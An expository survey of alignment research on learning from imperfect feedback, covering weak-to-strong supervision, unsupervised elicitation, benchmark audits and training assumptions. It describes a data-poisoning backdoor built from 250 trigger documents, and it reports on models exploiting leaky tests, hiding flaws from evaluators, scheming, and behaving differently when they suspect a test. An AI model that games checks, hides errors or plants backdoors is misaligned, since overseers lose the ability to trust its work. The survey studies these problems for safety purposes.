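The models came from the then-current GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. The students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

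Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, training with the added term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The students also copied the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the examples once. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to do so.

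Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. The student's training text already contained many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well. The student also had little reason to learn what mistakes small language models make, whereas a future model will probably have learned a great deal about the mistakes people make. That knowledge would make a human simulator easier to learn.

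### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for students that predict numbers, such as scores. All errors are average squared differences. Let C be the supervisor's error, A the student's error, and B the disagreement between the student and the supervisor. Then

A ≤ C − B.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A developer can measure the disagreement without knowing the true labels, and so can tell that the student's error is at least 0.08 lower than the supervisor's. Measuring the student's remaining error requires some trusted labels.

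The proof uses three assumptions. Let g be the truth, w the supervisor's labels and s the student, which is the model closest to w among all those that training can produce. Now replace s with a mixture that lies a small fraction t of the way from s to g. This mixture is also a model that training can produce if the truth is within the student's reach and the set of possible models is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The squared distance between the mixture and the labels is

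B − 2tc + t²A,

where c is the average of (g − s)(w − s). This can't be less than B because s is the closest model to the labels. When t is small, the last term is negligible, so c can't be positive. The third assumption, squared loss, gives the result, because g − w = (g − s) − (w − s) and therefore

C = A + B − 2c ≥ A + B.

This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees.

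Without convexity, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the student can answer only 0 or 1, the truth is 0 and the supervisor's label is 0.6. The student picks 1, which is closer to the label, and has an error of 1. The formula would have limited the error to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The guarantee also fails if the student can't match the truth. A student that can't answer below 1 disagrees with a supervisor who correctly answers 0, but this disagreement comes from the student's own limits. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms for a truth that the student can come close to but not match, and for a limited number of labels.

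The set of possible models is convex when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but usually not when they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the squared-loss result to classifiers, with KL divergence as the measure of disagreement.

Systematic errors don't violate any of the three assumptions, because the theorem allows the supervisor's labels to be any function. But they can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a supervisor scores answers for accuracy but adds points for length, and also has quirks unrelated to accuracy or length. The length bonus contributes 0.12 to the squared error, and the quirks contribute 0.08.

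| What the student can represent | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Accuracy and length | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy, length and the quirks | 0 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the student fits the labels perfectly and learns every mistake. A large improvement therefore also requires that the student cannot fit the supervisor's errors. This is the assumption that fails when the errors are systematic and the student is capable enough. More capable students are more likely to be able to learn both the truth and the errors. A model that predicts human judgements well can fit nearly all of people's predictable errors.

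In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) do not assume convexity or that the student can represent the true function. Their bound averages over many possible training runs and has an extra error term that vanishes if the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it. Under squared loss, the student's gain is then the variance among those supervisors. The student loses the mistakes that differ between supervisors but keeps the ones they share.

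Other theory concerns how the mistakes are spread over the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a bound that depends on whether wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. If the moderator misjudges only one in ten of the paid reviews that contain a complaint, a student that treats similar reviews alike could correct those mistakes, but if the moderator misjudges all of them, their closest neighbours are wrongly labelled too. *Trust Functions* (2026) gives a similar summary of recent theory, in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows the mistakes to be corrected.

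### Refining the labels

In *label refinement*, developers show the strong model some questions with the weak model's answers and have it write new answers, which they then use as training labels. The weak answers only need to elicit an ability the strong model already has.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that a strong model has several ways of answering and that good training would change only how often it uses each one. Suppose it can answer carefully or carelessly, and the developers want only careful answers. The strong model has to infer which way of answering the weak model's examples illustrate. If it mistakes the weak model's careful work for careless work 20% of the time, 20% of the refined labels will be careless.

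Refining the answers to more questions doesn't reduce this share. The method is therefore not *consistent*, meaning its result does not approach the target as the amount of data grows. Somerstep and colleagues proved that training directly on the weak labels is not consistent in this setting either, even when developers mix those labels with the strong model's original answers. Both sources are biased, and the biases generally don't cancel.

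They also constructed a consistent procedure based on deconvolution, a statistical technique for recovering a distribution from a blurred version of it. They describe the procedure as idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but it shows that the data contains more information than the usual methods extract.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

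*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier theories attribute to the student: more capacity, different regularisation (a limit on how closely it fits the labels), and early stopping. Early stopping works if the student learns the truth faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

In a simple model of training, a student that learns a component of the labels at speed v has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of it after time t. Suppose the truth has a squared size of 1 and a speed of 1, and the supervisor's mistakes have a squared size of 0.20 and a speed of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the mistakes, so its squared error is about 0.0005. At t = 500, it has also learned 99% of the mistakes, and its squared error has risen to almost 0.20.

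Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a student network trained on a smaller supervisor's labels. The supervisor has perfect data and makes mistakes only because it is too small. If the student stops training at the right time, its error can be about the square of the supervisor's, which is the best possible order. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor error of 0.01 would become a student error of roughly 0.0001. A student that trains forever ends up with the supervisor's error. If the target has both simple and complex parts, each part may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. For the standard type of network, these results depend on an approximation that they tested in simulations but did not prove.

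In that analysis the networks' features are fixed. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a student that learns its own features. Each example contains easy clues, hard clues or both, along with irrelevant noise. The supervisor can't use the hard clues, so it is right only half the time on examples without easy ones. The student can learn the hard clues from examples that contain both kinds, because the supervisor uses the easy clues to label those examples correctly.

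With plenty of data, the student gets almost every new example right early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the wrong labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, training until the student fitted every label raised its error to about the supervisor's level. With less data, a student that fits every label can still do well on new examples, but only if the dataset is above a certain size.

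These results depend on the supervisor's mistakes being either slow to learn or, on the hardest examples, no more frequent than correct labels. A preference for long answers is a simple mistake that a student might learn as quickly as the truth.

Choosing when to stop training is also difficult without trusted data. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when the student agreed most with the weak labels.

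### Looking for truth without labels

Developers who don't trust any labels could look for a pattern inside the model that behaves as truth should. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) does this with *contrast-consistent search*. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes one copy that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It records the model's internal activity for both copies. A simple formula, called a *probe*, turns each record into a probability that the answer is right, p for "Yes" and q for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

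(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. The method worked well even with little data, which suggested that truth is a prominent, easily found feature of the model's activity.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies the same conditions. For example, p could be 1 and q could be 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the other way round for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. The consistency conditions therefore can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property.

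The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe might not express most of these properties, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which properties trained probes detect in practice. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word.

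In another test, each prompt included the random opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This resembles the human simulator. Standard methods for finding the main pattern in data gave similar results without using the consistency conditions. The earlier successes thus seem to have depended on truth being the most prominent feature in those datasets.

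### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger condition. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, searches for a whole set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from each other. The score of a set is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

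where α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem contradict each other if both have the label "true". Without the second part, labelling everything "true" would score well. The search starts from a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

Training on the labels worked as well as training on correct ones for two tasks, checking solutions to school mathematics problems and recognising common misconceptions. On a third task, judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The method also reached 80% accuracy at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people.

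Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model with the method and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model assigned the scores, so they would not reveal any mistakes it shares with the assistant.

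The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the pretrained model links the sun to the quality of a poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains coherence methods as a preference for labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity can't identify what a person wants unless the language used for the descriptions already makes the truth simple. Coherence methods assume that training on a huge amount of text has produced such a language.

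Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used Llama models to test cases where this assumption is doubtful. They tried a range of methods, including probes and a less compute-intensive variant of internal coherence maximisation. When prompts for mathematics problems mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

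Unusual training data caused other failures. The methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. No unsupervised method ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers, did so 87% of the time with the larger Llama model but only 67% with the smaller one. The methods' predictions were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

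Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and supplementing unsupervised training with labels for easy tasks. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. They warn that developers may not notice these failures, because they would use such methods mainly on tasks for which nobody has correct labels.

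## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, different targets could produce the same feedback, and the learner needs an assumption to choose between them.

| Case | Worlds with the same feedback | Assumption that separates them | What the learner recovers | Cost if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data | Two groups of points, either of which may be the real one | Less than half of the data is bad, and honest data has a limited spread | The average, to within an error that more data doesn't remove (or a short list, if most data is bad) | An estimate that is far off or leaves out a real minority |
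| Wrong labels | Good moderators judging a mix of reviews, or poor moderators judging paid ones | Known error rates, some reviews of certain class, or three raters with independent mistakes | The best classifier | A classifier that repeats the raters' mistakes or swaps the classes |
| Corrupt rewards | A reward function and its mirror image | Few corrupt states, with a safe state or many views of each reward | Every true reward (or only a limit on regret, if there are no extra views) | Regret close to the maximum |
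| Imperfect checkers | All accepted answers are right, or some are wrong | On every question and throughout training, right answers pass more often than wrong ones | Right answers, but more slowly | Wrong answers take over while the acceptance rate rises |
| Preferences from behaviour | A person who pursues a goal, or one who wants the opposite and always fails | A rule for how people choose | The best policy for that person | An assistant that seeks what the person wants to avoid |
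| Evaluators with a partial view | Two outcomes that look alike, worth 4 and 0 or 104 and −100 | Known beliefs, and evaluators who sometimes notice each kind of problem | The value of every outcome, up to a constant | A model that hides errors or wastes effort on looking good |
| Debate | A sound argument, or one with a flaw that nobody can find | A judge who is right about single steps, and an argument that spells out every step or survives small errors | The correct verdict | A wrong verdict that the debaters steered the judge towards |
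| Weak supervisors | A supervisor who is always right, or one with a consistent blind spot | The student can't learn the supervisor's mistakes, or learns them later than the truth | A student with a lower error than its supervisor | A student that copies the mistakes |

### Six kinds of assumption

Most of these assumptions belong to one of six kinds.

1. Errors are few. Filtering works only if bad data is in the minority, and a majority vote on corrupt rewards works only if at most q states are corrupt.
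2. Errors have a known form. Examples are a moderator's error rates, a behavioural model and an evaluator's beliefs.
3. Errors are independent, as when three moderators make unrelated mistakes.
4. Some data is trusted, such as verified points, audited answers or a state where the reward is known to be right.
5. A judge can check single steps, as in debate.
6. Optimisation is limited. A quantilising agent picks at random among good options, and a student can stop training early.

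Many results combine several of these assumptions, and most also restrict what is being learned. For example, estimating an average requires both that errors are few and that the honest data have a limited spread.

### Which assumptions can replace which

Trusted data is the most versatile of the six. It can select the right answer from a list, reveal a moderator's error rates or serve as a safe state. It can also determine a reward function's sign. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to a reward function and its exact opposite, a single comparison with a known answer is enough to tell which is right, however complicated the function is. If such answers are correct only 90% of the time, two independent ones that agree give odds of 81 to 1 that they are correct.

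But trusted data isn't enough without other assumptions. If Maria's planner could be anything at all, we could know for certain how much she likes one meal and still learn nothing about how much she likes the others. Charikar and colleagues point out that a few verified points don't help a learner use a large untrusted dataset unless the learner assumes something about that dataset, for example that a fifth of it is honest.

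For corrupt rewards, trusted data and few errors can substitute for each other, because one view from a safe state is as good as a majority vote over more than 2q views. Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare ways a robot could learn what people value. A robot that watches a person act learns mainly about situations the person could soon reach, so it may get too few views of each one. Stories can describe any situation and are available almost anywhere, so more than 2q views are realistic. Careful human evaluations can take place in a lab that the designers have made safe, where one view is enough.

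A larger number of judges can't replace independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for the number of effective votes from n judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes. A hundred judges would be worth 2.26, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.29.

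Limiting optimisation can't replace a correct signal either. If the observed and true rewards follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of −0.3, choosing at random from the top tenth of answers by observed reward lowers the true reward by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and choosing from the top half lowers it by 0.24. Optimising less does less harm, but not optimising at all is best. Similarly, Rad and colleagues advise that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a misleading checker informative.

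Checkable steps help when nobody can supply trusted answers to the whole question. Debate lets the judge rule on a single step instead of a complete answer, but that ruling still has to be right. No chain of steps can establish what Maria wants unless the judge already has a view about which of her choices are mistakes.

### When the learner changes the errors

With contaminated data, wrong labels, recorded behaviour and weak supervisors, someone usually collects the feedback before learning starts. If 10% of the data is bad, that share stays the same whatever the learner does. In the other four cases, the learner's behaviour affects which errors occur. An agent can move to a corrupt state, a model can learn to write answers that fool a checker or hide problems from an evaluator, and debaters choose which step the judge sees.

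In those cases, a low error rate at the start is not enough. If a fraction c of a model's ordinary answers are bad, a random choice from its highest-scoring fraction x is bad with probability at most

c/x.

With c = 1%, the limit is 10% when the model chooses from its top tenth. When it chooses from its top hundredth, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. This is why the assumptions that errors are few and that optimisation is limited often have to be made together.

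A checker's error rate can also depend on which model writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Limits of information and limits of computation

In seven of the eight rows, the feedback is the same in both worlds, so no computer can tell the worlds apart. The exception is debate, where a critic with unlimited time could find the flaw in any false argument. The worlds look the same in that row only because the debaters and the judge can't compute enough.

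Limits on computation also matter in other cases, but only after an assumption has made the target identifiable. For instance, when each example has its own noise rate, a slow search can find the best boundary, but fast statistical query algorithms can't in general. When the target isn't identifiable, a more powerful learner may do worse, for example by finding more ways to fool a checker.

Charikar and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of limit are related. One of their methods looks for a hidden community in a network and assumes almost nothing about links outside that community. If the community makes up 10% of the network, each member needs about 1,000 links, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best fast method at the time needed about 100 links per member, but it worked only if all the data was genuine. They speculate that an adversary may become able to hide a pattern at the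 same point where fast algorithms stop finding it in random data.

### Which assumptions the feedback can test

If two worlds produce the same feedback and an assumption is true in only one of them, that feedback can't show the learner whether the assumption is true. But many assumptions also rule out some patterns of feedback, and a learner that sees one of those patterns knows that the assumption is false.

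Suppose we assume that three moderators make independent mistakes. The first moderator's labels have a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, whose labels have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. By the earlier formula, the square of the first moderator's correlation with the truth would be 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.07. No correlation can exceed 1, so the mistakes are not independent. A fourth moderator allows more checks, because six measured correlations then have to fit only four unknowns. However, the labels can show only that the moderators have one thing in common, which may be a reaction to enthusiasm rather than the truth.

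Other assumptions can be tested only with information from outside the feedback. Audits can show whether a checker accepts wrong answers, but they need to be large. Zhang found that answers written during training exposed 74 programming tasks with leaky tests that an earlier audit had passed. The audit had typically examined only 14 accepted answers per task. Even if 19% of a task's accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 14 has about a 5% chance of containing no wrong answers.

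Assumptions about which of Maria's choices count as mistakes are the hardest to test, because even predicting her behaviour perfectly wouldn't confirm them.

### Can learning start with no fully trusted feedback?

Nearly all children learn to speak grammatically, even though the people they learn from make mistakes, the corrections they get are sometimes wrong, and the rules have exceptions. Abram Demski uses this example in *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda for AI systems that learn norms with "no perfect feedback". This means that any label, rule, demonstration or reward may be wrong, and the learner should be able to discover this later.

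Demski wants feedback to count as evidence of limited strength. If the odds that a review is paid start out even and a label multiplies them by 10, two equally strong pieces of contrary evidence bring them to 10 to 1 against. If the learner treats the label as certain, no later evidence can overturn it. The learner should also be able to revise what feedback means. For example, it might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "bad".

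The two-world argument still applies to such a learner, because if all the feedback is the same in two worlds, any method of reinterpreting it will reach the same conclusions in both. Everitt and colleagues note that even with decoupled feedback, an agent without further assumptions can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point in terms of probability. To learn from Maria's behaviour, an assistant must know how likely that behaviour would be under each possible reward, and that likelihood is undefined until the assistant has some beliefs about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

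Demski accepts much of this. *Learning Normativity* concedes that learning without a trusted standard requires the right prior beliefs, which a preference for simple explanations doesn't supply. The system must also start out benign, generalising from feedback in ways that people trust, even if those ways are simplistic.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski's revised design, starts with a human-supplied distribution over question-answering systems that rarely produces a dangerous one, and a human-supplied rule for scoring these systems that takes human feedback literally. The method picks at random among the systems that score well. Those systems then propose a better distribution and a better scoring rule, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

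Demski worries that this repetition could remove the protection that quantilising gives. If one system in a million is dangerous and each round chooses from the top tenth, the upper bound on the risk grows tenfold each time and reaches 100% after six rounds. The design therefore needs each round to get better at recognising danger, and Demski had no proof that it would.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised a dilemma in the comments. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't consistently improve its interpretation. Demski replied that training could restart whenever new feedback arrives. After each restart, the system would first interpret all the feedback literally and then go through it again with the improved interpretation. This would take too much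 computation in practice, but Demski offered it as an ideal to approximate. Shah was not convinced, and they left the point unresolved.

Restarting seems to solve the problem of order. But it doesn't help if all the feedback shares a bias that neither the literal reading nor the starting distribution can reveal, because every restart will produce the same mistake.

The other side makes concessions too. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about people will suffice, given enough data. Shah agreed that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would probably fail for a sufficiently powerful system, but expected one to work for systems far more capable than humans, which could then help design the next ones.

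A learner therefore needs an assumption about the feedback as a whole, such as a limit on the number of corrupt states, but it doesn't need to trust any single piece of feedback completely. How weak such an assumption can be is an open question.

In favourable conditions, the first interpretation of the feedback can be very weak. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, and each round replaces it with the majority view of three independent interpretations from the round before. Over five rounds, accuracy rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. If the first interpretation is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 3% over the same five rounds. Hosseini and colleagues' method, which learns how far to trust each rater, had a similar tipping point. Real interpretations of the same feedback would share many mistakes, so improvement would be slower and might stop early.

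Even feedback that is usually wrong can be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose accepted answers were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Researchers used its verdicts to weight a vote among a model's answers, then trained the model on the winning answer. This beat training on a plain majority vote in all 15 comparisons, whereas using the same checker to discard answers did harm. The method assumes that the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but it doesn't require anyone to trust a particular verdict.

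## Which assumptions are plausible for frontier model training

AI companies publish little about how they train their most capable models. The evidence on whether the six kinds of assumption hold for these models comes mainly from public benchmarks, experiments on smaller models and a few studies of *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training.

### How rare the errors are

The best figures are for coding. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, which is then graded with tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%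 of them, or 82 tasks. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Most of the flawed tests were too strict. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests check fixes for three.

Tests like these reject good work, and using them in training would also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the software's release notes.

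OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1% of the public tasks) to be broken, while AI agents and a researcher, in a separate review, found 200 (27.4%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

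These benchmarks are used to evaluate models, and companies may take more care over the tasks they train on. But training requires far more tasks, so each one probably gets less human attention. In the one training set that Zhu and Kang corrected by hand, 62% of the sampled items were wrong. They think developers can often fix a faulty checking program, but expect wrong answer keys to remain a problem.

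### Why a tiny fraction can be too much

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an adversary can control some of this text. Earlier studies assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

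They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They were trying to create a *backdoor*, so that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then write gibberish.

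Poisoning succeeded with 250 documents at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An adversary who controlled 0.1% of that text could have inserted about 155,000 documents of the same length.

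This contamination is negligible by the standards of robust statistics. The filter's error, of order σ√e, would be about a thousandth of a standard deviation here. The backdoor is consistent with this bound because the bound applies to an average over all the data, and the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text. But every document that does contain the trigger is poisoned, so the contamination fraction is 100% in the one situation the adversary cares about, which the adversary can create by typing the trigger.

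Keeping the overall fraction of bad data small therefore protects a model's average behaviour but not its behaviour in rare situations. An adversary needs about the same number of bad documents however large the training set is, so the fraction they need shrinks as training sets grow.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the examples used later in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate test with a backdoor that made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. All of these behaviours are conspicuous, and the models are small by frontier standards. It is unclear whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model something subtler, or whether the backdoor would survive all the later stages of training.

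### Whether the errors have a known form

Frequent errors do little harm if the developer knows their form and can correct for them. But Zhu and Kang tested a loss correction and other modified algorithms, and none reliably helped. When half of the answer keys were wrong, the best of these algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, and scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct keys.

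The SWE-Bench Pro audit shows how hard it would be to specify an error model for real tests. It found four main types of flaw: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, misleading prompts, and tests that are too weak. The first three mostly cause good solutions to be rejected, and the last causes bad ones to be accepted. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of tasks, but the agent review did so in only 4.1%. A developer who wanted to correct for false positives would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

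*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI systems will make "alien mistakes" in their work, which people would be unlikely to make and so may not look for. For example, an AI agent might write a test of whether another model is deceptive and save it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to that model. Experience with human mistakes would be of little help in catching errors like this.

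### Whether the errors are independent

Rerunning a unit test adds no new information. Different judges could in principle correct each other, but nine leading AI judges have been found to be worth about two independent votes, which suggests that their mistakes overlap heavily.

There are good reasons to expect AI agents to share biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that they may share weights, architectures and training data, and that agents trained against the same reward model will inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, but they did not all learn from the same reward model.

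Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If such a model judges another model's answers, the second model can raise its score by writing more like the judge. A model from the judge's own family may already write like it before training starts.

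Treating shared errors as independent can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose developers run ten tests to find out whether a model is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Each test is three times as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming than if it is. If the tests' errors are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming from 50% to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that makes a scheming model give the same results as a harmless one. Ten reassuring results then leave about a 9% chance of scheming, and a hundred more from tests with the same possible flaw would hardly lower it.

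*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this problem in safety research done by AI agents. Agents can quickly produce many papers, which may all rest on the same assumption without anyone noticing. A reviewer could ask for a few key papers instead, but would then depend on someone's judgement about which papers are key.

### Whether trusted data exists

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to create trusted data. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and only 500 were included in the benchmark. According to OpenAI, the benchmark was a big improvement on the original collection, but at least one task in six still had serious flaws. Some of these flaws mattered only once models could solve most of the sound tasks.

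AI is also reducing the work that audits take. OpenAI used agents that could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts, and it reports that flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. But the agents found fewer than half as many tasks with weak tests as the engineers did, so an audit by agents alone would have missed many of the errors that training can exploit.

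Developers can create examples with a known flaw even for tasks that nobody can grade reliably. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) recommends taking a real question and answer and making the answer worse. An evaluator sees either the original or the altered version, without knowing which. Comparing evaluators who have an AI assistant with those who don't shows whether the assistant helps people find the flaw. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model.

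Planting flaws in answers measures the evaluators rather than the answers, and it assumes that planted flaws resemble natural ones. An audience member at Leike's talk objected that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of mistakes. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, and added that an AI assistant might be especially good at recognising flaws that an AI system plants.

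A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In a post about how models reason about their own situation, OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. So even a developer who knows the right answer to every test question may not know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Whether people can check the steps

Computer-checked proofs are the strongest case for this assumption. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules, so no human has to judge the steps. A wrong proof can pass only if the checker has a bug. The assumption is less secure for proofs in ordinary prose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models.

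People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers. A careless translation of a theorem about differences may therefore be much easier to prove than the real theorem, and a model would get the full reward for proving it. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it takes much less work than checking the whole argument.

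Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the advantage extends well beyond mathematics because evaluation is generally easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. A programmer who could not find a bug in a large program can often confirm it once shown the line and an input that triggers it. Computer scientists likewise believe that, for many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, although nobody has proved it. Leike acknowledged exceptions such as encryption, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the code.

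Leike wanted to build on this in levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can evaluate alone. Developers train assistants on these tasks, and people use those assistants to evaluate harder tasks at level two. Assistants trained at level two help with level three, and so on. Leike claimed that alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, reaching level two would give developers all the alignment research that has no flaws a person could confirm once they were pointed out.

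The bug example also shows a weakness of this argument. A person can confirm a bug that an assistant reports, but cannot confirm that there are no others. If the assistant reports nothing, the program may be correct, or the assistant may have missed a bug or chosen not to report it, so approving the program depends on trusting the assistant.

Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. A model may be better than its developers at judging which level a task belongs to. It could then identify tasks that are too hard for them to evaluate and behave in any way on those. Leike also guessed that society evaluates its hardest tasks badly, giving economic policy as an example.

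*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* disputes the claim about alignment research. It distinguishes *crisp* tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but human judgement may be systematically wrong on others, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one.

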